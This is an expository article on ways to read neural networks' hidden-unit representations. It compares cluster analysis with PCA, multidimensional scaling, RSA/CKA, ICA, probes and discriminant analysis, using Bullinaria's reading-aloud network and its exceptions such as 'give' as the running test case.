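# Ways to read a neural network's internal representations besides cluster analysis

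## Hidden unit space, and what cluster analysis misses in it

A neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, until the network produces the right output for each input. The weights then hold what the network has learned, but they are thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose and that have no obvious meaning. Researchers who study internal representations try to make sense of them by examining the activity between input and output. They look at which inputs produce similar patterns of activity, what information the patterns carry, and which parts of the patterns affect the output.

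In the 1980s, cognitive scientists built small networks, called connectionist models, to study reading and language. They usually began by examining the networks' internal patterns with cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups patterns by similarity. Cluster analysis shows the broad regularities a network has learned, but it does worse with exceptions and can put an item in the wrong group even when the network handles that item perfectly. Researchers have since turned to other methods. They plot the same patterns in two or three dimensions, look for directions that separate one kind of input from another, trace the network's weights, or remove units and record what the network can no longer do. Researchers now use methods related to most of these to study large language models.

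### Hidden units and their activations

A simple network of the 1980s has three layers. The input units carry a description of the input, the output units carry the answer, and the hidden units lie in between. Each hidden unit adds up the values that reach it, multiplying each by the weight of its connection, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, give the rule as

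$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E_i}}$$

where $s_j$ is the value of unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $s_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. The second formula is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A strongly negative total gives an activation near 0, a strongly positive one gives an activation near 1, and a total of zero gives exactly 0.5. Each unit also has a threshold, which shifts the curve to one side. Weights can be negative, in which case activity in one unit lowers the activation of another.

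For each input, the hidden layer produces a list of activations, one per hidden unit. Hidden unit space has one axis for each hidden unit, and each input is a point whose coordinates are its activations. With two hidden units, the points lie on a plane. Nobody can picture a space with 300 axes, but distances between points are calculated in the same way.

In a network of this kind, the output units receive only that point. Each one computes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, using its own weights. So any information about an input that affects the network's output must be in the point's position. The difficulty is knowing which aspects of the position to look at.

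### How hierarchical cluster analysis works

Hierarchical cluster analysis looks at distances. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to any number of axes. For two points $p$ and $q$ it is

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}$$

The procedure begins with every point as its own group. It merges the two closest groups, computes the new group's distance to each of the others, and repeats until only one group remains. Once a group has more than one member, the analyst needs a rule for the distance between groups. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, single linkage uses the smallest, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs. The merges form a tree whose leaves are the inputs. Two branches join at a height equal to the distance at which they merged, so a low join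 means a close resemblance.

Cluster analysis doesn't use labels. The analyst names the leaves of the tree afterwards and checks whether the branches make sense. A large part of the method's appeal is that a branch can turn out to contain only vowels without anyone having grouped them.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg made cluster analysis of hidden units widely known with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. Its input was a seven-letter window that moved along the text, and it used 80 hidden units to produce the phoneme (speech sound) for the middle letter. They analyzed a network that was 95% correct on 1000 common words. They averaged its hidden activations for each letter-sound pair, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space, and clustered the points into a tree. The top split separated vowels from consonants completely. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while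 the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the procedure on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not find units that did the same job in different networks, but the trees agreed apart from some details.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman got an equally striking tree from a network that read short sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. The input gave each of 29 words an arbitrary code that carried no information about its grammar or meaning. When Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word and clustered the averages, nouns separated from verbs. Among the nouns, living things separated from objects, people from animals, and food from things that break.

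Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argued that trees like these mainly reveal something about the training data rather than the networks. His evidence was a study by Finch and Chater that involved no network. They counted how often each word in a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups occurred within two places of various common words, then clustered the words by those counts. The resulting clusters closely resembled Elman's categories and in some cases improved on them.

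Averaging makes this worry more serious because the hidden state in Elman's network depended partly on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of words. Their average states would therefore resemble each other to some extent even if the network had learned nothing. Elman acknowledged this risk and recommended clustering single occurrences as a check. Thornton probably goes too far in treating the trees as hardly about the networks, since it is worth knowing that a network has picked up the statistics of its training text. But even if every branch of a tree makes sense, the tree alone doesn't show whether it describes the network or the text. Telling the two apart requires items on which the network's answer goes against the general pattern in the data.

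### A network that reads words aloud

English spelling has many such items. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) analyses a descendant of NETtalk that had learned many of them. This network is a useful test case for every method of reading hidden activations.

The network's input is a window of 13 letter positions, each with 26 units, one per letter of the alphabet. It has 300 hidden units and two sets of 38 output units, with one unit per phoneme in each set. A word slides through the window so that each of its letters takes the central position in turn, and the network has to output the sound of that letter. The correct output is usually one phoneme and a blank, but the "x" in "box" needs two phonemes, and the silent "e" in "cake" needs two blanks. The training procedure matches letters to sounds without any alignment done by hand. For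 a word like "huge", it considers every possible alignment and trains on whichever one already gives the smallest error. Over many words, this leads it to choose the sensible alignments.

The training set was 2998 one-syllable words, averaging 4.25 letters each. Every letter of every word produces its own pattern of activations, so the training data occupy 12,744 points in a 300-dimensional space. After training, the network correctly pronounced all 2998 words, including the irregular ones, and 164 of a standard set of 166 non-words (98.8%). Its score on the non-words shows that it had learned general rules and not just a list of words. The network is a good test of methods of analysis because it made no errors on the training words, so if an analysis places one of them with the wrong sound, the fault lies in the analysis.

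Bullinaria used three hundred hidden units, about ten times what the task requires, because simulating the effects of brain damage on reading called for a network that would decline gradually, with no single unit mattering much. The drawback is that the activity is spread thinly over many units.

Most of the examples use the letter "i". The general rule is that "i" is short, as in "tint", unless a final "e" lengthens it, as in "gibe". Words that follow this rule are regular items. Words ending in "-ind", such as "find" and "kind", have a long vowel without a final "e". They form a sub-rule, a smaller pattern that overrides the general rule for a group of words. "Give" and "pint" are exceptions, single words that break the rule.

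### What the trees showed

A tree of all 12,744 points would require about 81 million distances and be too large to read. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, a longer treatment of the same network, therefore starts with averages, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did. It uses 65 averages, one for each of the main pairings of letter and phoneme. The tree groups vowels, consonants and silent letters separately, much as one would hope, with a few oddities, such as the letter "k" with its ordinary sound among the silent letters. Some branches follow spelling. For example, "a" with the vowel sound of "hot" joins the other cases of "a" and not the cases of "o". Others follow sound, as with "i" and "y". Replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of the absolute differences along each axis gives a similar tree.

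Bullinaria clustered 72 words containing a single "i". The tree mostly separated short vowels from long ones, but it misplaced some individual words that the network pronounces correctly: "give" was next to "gibe", "pint" was with "tint", and the "-ind" words were in the branch for short vowels.

The leaf labels in the 1994 paper run through 33 words without a final "e" and then 39 words with one, so the tree has in effect sorted the words by spelling. Spelling correctly predicts the sound of "i" in 65 of the 72 words. The exceptions are "give", "pint", "hind", "bind", "find", "kind" and "mind". A reader who had only the tree would conclude that the network had learned the rule about final "e" and would have no reason to think it had learned anything else. This case bears out Thornton's worry, because anyone could draw the same top split from a word list without the network.

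A tree of 68 words containing "a" or "o" had a different problem. The "a" words divided fairly well by sound, and the average for each sound lay near the middle of its own words. The "o" words clustered poorly, and the averages for their sounds seemed to lie closer to one another than to the words they were computed from. Trees of averages, such as NETtalk's and Elman's, can therefore look tidy even when the individual items do not cluster well.

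### Why "give" lands beside "gibe"

A small example makes the mechanism visible. The numbers here are invented and come from no real network. Suppose that a network has two hidden units, and that four words produce these activations for the letter "i":

| Word | Vowel | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Distance from "give" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tint | short | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| lint | short | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
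| gibe | long | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| give | short | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0 |

The closest pair is "tint" and "lint", at a distance of 0.07, so they merge first. "Give" and "gibe" merge next, at 0.30. The two pairs then join at a height of 0.75 under single linkage, 0.83 under average linkage and 0.89 under complete linkage. All three rules produce the same tree, which wrongly pairs "give" with "gibe".

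Hidden unit 1 is responsible because it is high for the two words with a final "e" and low for the others, and the gap of 0.78 between "give" and "tint" on that axis outweighs the differences on hidden unit 2. Euclidean distance weights all axes equally, but the output layer can give hidden unit 2 more weight and so still separate "give" from "gibe". Bullinaria says the basic reason for the misplaced words is that the network doesn't use Euclidean distance, or any other distance, between points in hidden unit space.

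The invented example also shows that the tree is fragile, because two networks with identical behaviour can produce different trees. If we multiply every activation of hidden unit 1 by 0.1 on its way to the output layer, and multiply that unit's output weights by 10, the outputs don't change. But "give" is now 0.13 from "tint" and still 0.30 from "gibe", so the tree groups it with the short vowels.

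For language models, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same argument in general form. Any invertible linear transformation of a model's final hidden state, such as stretching, skewing or rotating it, can be offset by a change in the next set of weights, leaving every output probability the same. The transformation can change the distances and angles between states, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to treat the Euclidean ones as correct. A follow-up by Hu, Cao and colleagues, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), replaces the standard inner product, from which Euclidean lengths and angles derive, with one computed from the model's own representations. The argument is slightly weaker for a small sigmoid network, because its activations have a natural range from 0 to 1. But that range comes from the shape of the sigmoid and doesn't show how heavily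 the output layer relies on a unit.

A second problem, which two hidden units cannot illustrate, is that the distances in the real network were nearly all the same. The mean distance was 3.8 among the 72 "i" words (standard deviation 0.8), 4.0 among the 65 averages (0.6), and 4.4 among the "a" and "o" words (0.9). Bullinaria comments that "clustering doesn't make much sense anyway" under these conditions, because points in a space with enough dimensions tend to spread out as evenly as they can. Cluster analysis always produces a tree, but here small differences in distance decide which branch a word joins.

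Cluster analysis can easily miss an exception. A distance of 3.8 across 300 units corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.22 per unit. If two words at that distance came to differ by a further three units, each by a substantial 0.5, the distance would rise only to 3.9, an increase of a small fraction of the standard deviation. A few units could therefore determine the vowel but barely affect the tree. Removing surplus units does not solve the problem, since the exceptions still fell into the wrong clusters when Bullinaria trained a version with only 30 hidden units, close to the minimum for the task.

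Recent experiments suggest that the problem goes well beyond reading aloud. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. A weighted sum was enough to compute the easy feature, but the hard one depended on a highly nonlinear combination of inputs. The network reported both perfectly on new data, and its final layer did the same kind of job for each. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for only around 5%. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), included networks with one hard feature and one to four easy ones. With few easy features, the hard feature's clusters were clearly visible in a two-dimensional plot, but with four, most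 were difficult to make out unless they were already marked.

Lampinen and colleagues report that features a network learns first, or that are more common in the data, also tend to take up more of the variance. Both descriptions fit the rule about final "e" better than they fit the pronunciation of "give". If the result applies to English words, it would explain why the exceptions are so faint in a tree built on distances, but this is an inference because the experiments used artificial features.

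### Four kinds of evidence

Misplaced words such as "give" raise a question about what it means for the network to represent a word. The network represents "give" as a word like "gibe" if we judge by the position of its point in hidden unit space, but not if we judge by its pronunciation, which is correct.

Descriptive evidence, such as a cluster tree, shows which activations are close together, which groups they form, and along which lines they spread out. Decoding evidence shows what an observer can predict from the activations. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict, for instance, whether the vowel is long or short. A probe may classify "give" correctly even though its activation lies among those of the long vowels.

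A successful probe doesn't establish that the network uses the information, because the probe has its own weights. Weight-based evidence partly addresses this by examining what the network's own weights take from the activations. A large difference in a unit's activation matters little if the unit's output weights are tiny. Causal evidence comes from changing the activations and observing the output, for example by silencing a hidden unit and checking whether the network's pronunciation of "give" now rhymes with "hive". Lampinen and colleagues treat a pattern of activity as a representation if an observer can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing the pattern also changes the behaviour in the expected way.

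The gap between description and decoding is just as wide in language models. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) gave 36,308 Reddit comments to seven open models with roughly one to nine billion parameters. Human annotators had labeled each comment with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They clustered the models' hidden states with K-means, which requires choosing the number of clusters in advance, and tried every number from 2 to 35. In all seven models, the cleanest division was into two clusters, roughly positive and negative feeling. Fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs of emotions that most often shared a cluster in every model.

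Probes on the same hidden states picked up distinctions between the finer emotions that the clusters hardly show. They recovered the 28 labels with macro F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.40, on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare labels count as much as common ones. Those scores are far from perfect, but the best model reached only 0.29 when asked outright to choose from the 28 labels. Iyer and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims that a model "represents" an emotion should specify whether the claim is about geometry, decodable information or information the model causally uses. Their own experiments do not test causal use. They also did not train a probe specifically on fear against nervousness, the closest thing in their data to "give" and "gibe", so it remains open whether a probe could tell those two apart.

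### Where a cluster tree is the right tool

Hierarchical cluster analysis still has uses despite the limits described above. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it, with Euclidean distance and average linkage, to internal activation patterns from GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots. The analysis uses 1000 patterns from each of 24 tasks. A second model, which processes both images and text, then writes a short label for what the examples nearest each cluster's centre have in common. Because cluster analysis needs no labelled data, it has an advantage over a probe in a first survey, when nobody yet knows which distinctions to look for. A probe can only find distinctions the analyst has thought to test.

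Hierarchical clustering is impractical for large datasets because it needs the distance between every pair of points, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of points. The robot study's 24,000 patterns require 288 million distances, and a million words of text would require 500 billion. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for language models, hierarchical clustering gives coherent groups but only works on small datasets, while K-means handles large ones but may give less coherent groups. The paper's alternative learns a codebook, a fixed set of reference patterns, and needs about as much computation as K-means.

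A tree that smooths over exceptions can also be what the analyst wants. As Bullinaria points out, the whole purpose of many networks is to find the regularities in their data, and the exceptions are often just noise. For example, one of NETtalk's training texts was a transcript of a child's informal speech, in which the same word often had several pronunciations, and some of the network's supposed errors turned out to correct inconsistencies in the transcript. A summary that leaves out the odd cases is better for data like this. Exceptions matter more in a reader's vocabulary, because the most common English words are also among the most irregular.

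## Drawing the space in fewer dimensions

A cluster tree shows which points are close together, but not where they are in the space. A map gives every point a position, so it can show that a word is at the edge of a group or halfway between two groups. The hidden unit space of Bullinaria's reading network has 300 dimensions, so a two-dimensional map has to leave most of it out. Methods for drawing such maps differ in what they try to keep.

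### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps as much of the variance, or spread, of the points as it can. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that one, and so on. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix. If $P_{i\alpha}$ is the activation of hidden unit $i$ for input $\alpha$, and $\langle P_i \rangle$ is the unit's mean activation over all inputs, the entries of the matrix are

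$$S_{ij} = \sum_\alpha (P_{i\alpha} - \langle P_i \rangle)(P_{j\alpha} - \langle P_j \rangle)$$

An entry on the diagonal measures how much one unit varies. An entry off the diagonal is positive if two units tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. (Many textbooks also divide by the number of points, which changes neither the directions nor their shares of the variance.)

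The directions that PCA looks for are the eigenvectors of this matrix, meaning the directions $v$ that the matrix stretches without turning:

$$S v = \lambda v$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so dividing one of them by their sum gives the share of the variance along its direction. PCA loses information only when the analyst keeps the first two or three components and drops the rest, because until then it has only rotated the axes.

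The four invented words from the example of "give" and "gibe" are enough to work through. Their mean activations are 0.51 on hidden unit 1 and 0.41 on hidden unit 2, and the covariance matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.587 & 0.212 \\ 0.212 & 0.122 \end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.669 and 0.040, so the first component accounts for about 94% of the variance. It points along (0.93, 0.36), mostly in the direction of hidden unit 1. To get a word's score on this component, we subtract each unit's mean from the word's activation, multiply the two differences by 0.93 and 0.36 respectively, and add the products.

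| Word | Vowel | First component (94%) | Second component (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tint | short | -0.42 | 0.04 |
| lint | short | -0.39 | -0.02 |
| gibe | long | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| give | short | 0.34 | -0.15 |

The first component places "give" next to "gibe" and far from "tint", the same error as in the tree. On the second component, a cut at 0.1 correctly separates "gibe" from the three words with short vowels. But the second component accounts for only 6% of the variance, so anyone who kept only one component would discard it.

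On the real network, PCA shows the broad structure well but the details poorly. When Bullinaria plotted the averages for the 65 letter-sound pairings on the first two components, the vowels, consonants and silent letters separated. But "give", the "-ind" words and many other exceptions were still in the wrong place when he plotted single words. Over the full training set, the first three components account for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance. If all 300 directions had equal shares, each would account for a third of one percent, so the space does have some structure. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out 83% of the variance. The version of the network with 30 hidden units is only a little better, at 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%.

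Bullinaria attributes the misplaced words to this thin spread of variance over many components. That can't be the whole explanation, because "give" is also misplaced in the invented example, where one component accounts for nearly all the variance. Keeping all 300 components wouldn't help either, because that would only rotate the axes of the original space and leave every distance unchanged.

PCA is still one of the most common first steps in studying a network. Researchers also apply it to the successive states of networks that process sequences and to hidden units' contributions to an output.

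### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is designed to preserve distances instead of variance. In the version Bullinaria used, which Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed in the 1960s, a computer places the points on the page and shifts them a little at a time until the order of their distances, from the closest pair to the farthest, matches the order in the full space as closely as possible. If the starting positions come from PCA, the final map is at least as good as the PCA plot by this standard. The procedure can get stuck in an arrangement that no small shift improves, so researchers usually try several starting positions and keep the best result.

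A rank correlation measures how well the two sets of distances match. It is 1 if they have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. For the 65 averages, the two-dimensional MDS map reached 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. A single dimension gave 0.50, and a third dimension raised the figure only to 0.88. The map also showed "ch", "ph", "sh" and "th" as a separate group, which the PCA plot did not, and made it easier to see why the tree had put "k" among the silent letters.

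For single words, the rank correlation was 0.90, against 0.83 for PCA. The exceptions and sub-rules were still a problem, but they now tended to lie at the edges of clusters. This is an improvement over the tree, which cannot show that a word is a marginal member of its branch. With more points, however, the correlations fell, and words close together in the full space often ended up apart on the map. Bullinaria warns against making detailed predictions from such plots, because nobody can tell which of the lost information mattered.

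A better rank correlation also doesn't mean that a map represents exceptions better. In the four-word example, the first principal component puts all six distances between the words in the correct order, giving a rank correlation of 1, but it still places "give" next to "gibe". MDS shows the distances in hidden unit space more faithfully, but the output layer doesn't use those distances.

### Comparing networks through their distances

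Distances can also be used to compare networks, without a map or a tree. Two networks trained on the same task may have different numbers of hidden units, and even if the numbers match, unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in the other. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used this to object to the idea that a concept's meaning is its position in a network's space. They argued that if two networks (or two people) don't share the same dimensions, there is no way to establish that their spaces are even similar.

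In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compared two networks by running the same inputs through both, calculating the distance between every pair of inputs in each hidden unit space, and correlating the two lists of distances. The axes of the two spaces don't need to match, because shifting, rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change its distances. The correlation also ignores any difference in overall scale. Laakso and Cottrell considered comparing cluster trees, but they knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are.

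The test of the method used networks with three hidden units that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the same light measurements in one of four codes: decimal numbers, binary digits, overlapping bumps of activity, or a code that simply numbered the samples in order. Five networks learned from each code. Networks that shared a code had correlations above 0.87, although they had started from different random weights. Networks trained on the decimal, binary and bump codes also correlated with one another above 0.8. The binary inputs had correlated with the decimal and bump inputs at only about 0.6, so training had made the networks more alike than their inputs were. Correlations with the networks trained on sample numbers were somewhat lower.

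These high figures are not very surprising, because any network that solves this task must put samples of one color near each other and apart from the rest, and that alone would make the distances correlate. But the method does provide a number that anyone can check, whereas Sejnowski and Rosenberg had compared the cluster trees of their NETtalk networks only by eye.

Neuroscientists adopted the same idea in 2008 and called it representational similarity analysis (RSA). In the procedure described by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the researcher measures how much the patterns produced by each pair of stimuli differ and records the results in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per stimulus. The table has the same format whatever produced the patterns, so researchers can use it to compare a brain region with a neural network.

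Machine learning researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which works with similarities instead of distances. Let $K_{ab}$ be the dot product of the patterns for inputs $a$ and $b$ in one network, after subtracting each unit's mean, and let $L_{ab}$ be the same quantity in the other network. In its simplest, linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab} L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L_{ab}^2}}$$

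The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Alex Williams showed in 2024 that CKA and RSA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a similar centering step.

A single score for a whole space is poor at revealing exceptions. Bullinaria's 72 words with "i" form 2556 pairs, and "give" belongs to only 71 of them, or under 3%, so a second network could put "give" somewhere else entirely and the correlation would hardly change. Other objections are more general. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that matching dissimilarities pair by pair cannot capture the shape of a space, such as whether the points form a ring, so they use tools from topology that can. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers draw mistaken conclusions about mechanism from RSA, and that this could explain why studies disagree about whether deep networks represent images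 as primates do.

### Variance and importance

PCA, RSA and CKA all give more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. (The eigenvalues of $K$ are the same variances that PCA computes.) This makes sense if the network relies most on those directions. That wasn't true in the invented example or in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, where an easy feature accounted for about ten times as much variance as a hard one that the networks output just as accurately.

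The basic network in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The paper measured how much variance a feature accounts for by using its value to predict every activation in the last hidden layer, then calculating the share of the total variance that the predictions captured. On the first two principal components, the points formed two neat clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature made little difference to where a point fell. Someone who saw only this plot might well conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

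Two details are further evidence that variance is a poor measure of importance. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew most while the network was improving on the hard one. Even before training, a probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, so training did little to make it readable there.

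The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. The gap also arises partly because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that not both are, or by checking separately for each input being on alone. These methods produce different patterns of activity, and a network that mixes them spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

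The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled one another, although the networks trained on easier tasks could not do the hard ones.

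Treating all directions equally, regardless of variance, would not solve the problem. The network with two outputs takes only two weighted sums from its last hidden layer, so all but two dimensions of that layer are irrelevant to what it does, and most of the directions with little variance are noise. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that the easy feature, which dominates the plots, does affect the network's behaviour. So a feature that stands out in a PCA plot may well matter, though one missing from the plot may matter just as much.

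A more direct test is to run a network using only its main components. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers learned to complete strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the matching opening bracket, which may be far back in the string. To find it, the network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier position, then draws mostly on the positions whose keys fit the query.

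Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1000 training strings and found their main directions with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They reduced all keys and queries to those directions and ran the rest of the network as usual. With only four dimensions, the network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced network's predictions often differed from the original's. Replacing each key and query with the nearest cluster center produced a similar gap. The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the network needs for unfamiliar strings.

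Similar gaps appeared in larger transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Reducing the keys and queries of one component to 16 dimensions cut agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on languages the network had not seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, and there was none for Java with deeper nesting than in training.

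*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, gives evidence that principal components can be meaningful. It acknowledges that they might not be, since PCA can produce wave patterns from data that contain no waves. But it reports that a subset of the components recovers most of the network's original performance, which would be hard to explain if they meant nothing. Even so, components could recover most of the performance and still miss the exceptions. The rule about final "e" alone gets 90% of Bullinaria's "i" words right, and all the errors are sub-rule words or exceptions.

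### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) also looks for directions in the space, but it doesn't rank them by variance. The method is old, but researchers have recently applied it to language models. Liu and Han (2026) built a set of tools around it in *ICA Lens*. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internal features of language models, featured the tools on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, on November 9, 2026.

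ICA first subtracts the mean from the activations and then whitens them, rescaling the principal components so that all of them have the same variance. Every direction then has equal variance, so PCA can no longer distinguish between them. ICA then rotates the axes to make the values along each one as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Values along a random direction in a large network tend to follow a bell curve because they mix many small influences. Values along a direction that responds to one particular thing are near zero for most inputs and very large for a few.

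Liu and Han measure the departure from a bell curve by excess kurtosis. For values $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$ along some direction, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Suppose one direction has the value 1 for half of all words and 0 for the rest, while a second has the value 1 for one word in a hundred and 0 for the rest. The variance is 0.25 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second, so PCA ranks the rare feature far below the common one. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve, is -2 for the common feature and 95 for the rare one. Exceptions are rare by definition, so ICA is a more promising tool than PCA for finding them.

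Whitening alone changes the four-word example. Once the two components have equal variance, "give" is 2.19 from "lint", 2.66 from "tint" and 2.76 from "gibe", so its nearest neighbour is a word with the same vowel. Whitening also cancels any stretching or skewing of the original space, so it avoids the objection that such changes can alter the distances without altering the network's behaviour. ICA Lens loses some of this advantage because it first scales every activation pattern to the same length, and the length depends on the original axes. Liu and Han do this because language models produce a few enormous activations that otherwise prevent the calculation from converging.

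They applied ICA to three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activation patterns from each layer. Annotators then examined 50 randomly chosen components per model to identify what each one responded to, and labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. A second expert tested those labels on new sentences written to fit the label or narrowly miss it, and found 121 supported and six partly supported. One component in GPT-2, labeled as gaming language, scored 21.5 on advice about a video game and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about dinner. In a separate test, simple classifiers that used only a handful of components to recognize topics and other properties of a text consistently did better with ICA components, which are chosen by kurtosis, than with principal components, which are chosen by variance.

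Liu and Han also switched off the components most closely tied to a topic. This weakened a probe for that topic and had comparatively little effect on probes for other topics. But they measured the effect on the probes, not on the text the model would write, so this is weaker evidence of what the model uses than the experiments on brackets and code.

ICA can find at most as many components as the space has dimensions, so if a model has more features than that, some will stay mixed together. Whitening also amplifies noise. In a network like Bullinaria's, with 300 dimensions and only 12,744 points, the axes can be rotated in so many ways that ICA could find a direction in which a single word stands out by chance, and that direction would look just like one the network uses to pronounce "give".

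## Finding directions with labelled examples

Discriminant analysis is the standard statistical method for finding directions with labelled examples. Unlike cluster analysis, PCA and ICA, it uses what the analyst already knows about the inputs. For example, anyone who studies a reading network knows which words have a long vowel and which have a short one, and can use those labels to search for a direction in hidden unit space that separates the two groups. The probes that researchers now train on language models are closely related to discriminant analysis. The main weakness of both methods is that they can find directions that the network doesn't use.

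### Canonical discriminant analysis

Canonical discriminant analysis (CDA) starts from the same covariance matrix $S$ as PCA and splits it into two parts, $S = W + B$. The within-group part $W$ measures how far the points lie from the mean of their own group. The between-group part $B$ measures how far the group means lie from the overall mean:

$$W_{ij} = \sum_g \sum_{\alpha \in g} (P_{i\alpha} - \langle P_i \rangle_g)(P_{j\alpha} - \langle P_j \rangle_g)$$

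$$B_{ij} = \sum_g n_g (\langle P_i \rangle_g - \langle P_i \rangle)(\langle P_j \rangle_g - \langle P_j \rangle)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of points in group $g$, and $\langle P_i \rangle_g$ is the mean activation of hidden unit $i$ in that group. Along any direction $v$, the share of the variance that lies between the groups is

$$\frac{B}{S} = \frac{v^\top B\, v}{v^\top S\, v}$$

The ratio is 0 if the groups have the same mean along $v$, and 1 if each group has a single value of its own along $v$. CDA finds the directions with the highest ratios by solving $S^{-1}B\,v = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio along $v$. With $G$ groups there are at most $G-1$ useful directions, so two groups give only one.

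For the four invented words, the direction that best separates "gibe" from the three with short vowels is (-0.15, 0.99), which is almost entirely hidden unit 2. "Lint" scores 0.22 on it, "give" 0.26, "tint" 0.28 and "gibe" 0.55, so "give" is now grouped with the words that share its vowel. The direction accounts for only about 10% of the total variance, but its B/S is 0.98, compared with 0.44 for the first principal component.

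Rescaling a hidden unit can change the tree, but it makes no difference to CDA. If hidden unit 1's activations are divided by ten, CDA multiplies that unit's weight by ten, and the ratio stays the same.

### Intersecting regions

Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, applied CDA to a network that had to keep track of which features belong together in a simple visual scene. Each scene had two locations, and each location was either empty or held one object with one of three colors and one of three shapes. Each location therefore had 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 possible states, which makes 100 possible scenes. The network had 12 input units, 20 hidden units and 12 output units, and it learned to reproduce its input.

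Wiles and Ollila first sorted the 100 hidden patterns by color into ten groups, such as scenes with one red object, with two red objects, or with one red and one blue. In a two-dimensional plot of the CDA directions, each group formed its own cluster. All the scenes with something red lay in one region and all those with something blue lay in another, and the scenes with one red and one blue object lay where the two regions overlapped. When Wiles and Ollila regrouped the same patterns by shape, a different pair of directions showed the same arrangement for triangles, circles and squares.

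A single tree of clusters cannot show this structure, because any two branches of a tree either share no members or one contains the other. A scene with a red and a blue object belongs to both the red scenes and the blue scenes, and neither set contains the other. A tree that divided the scenes by color would also scatter the triangles across all its branches.

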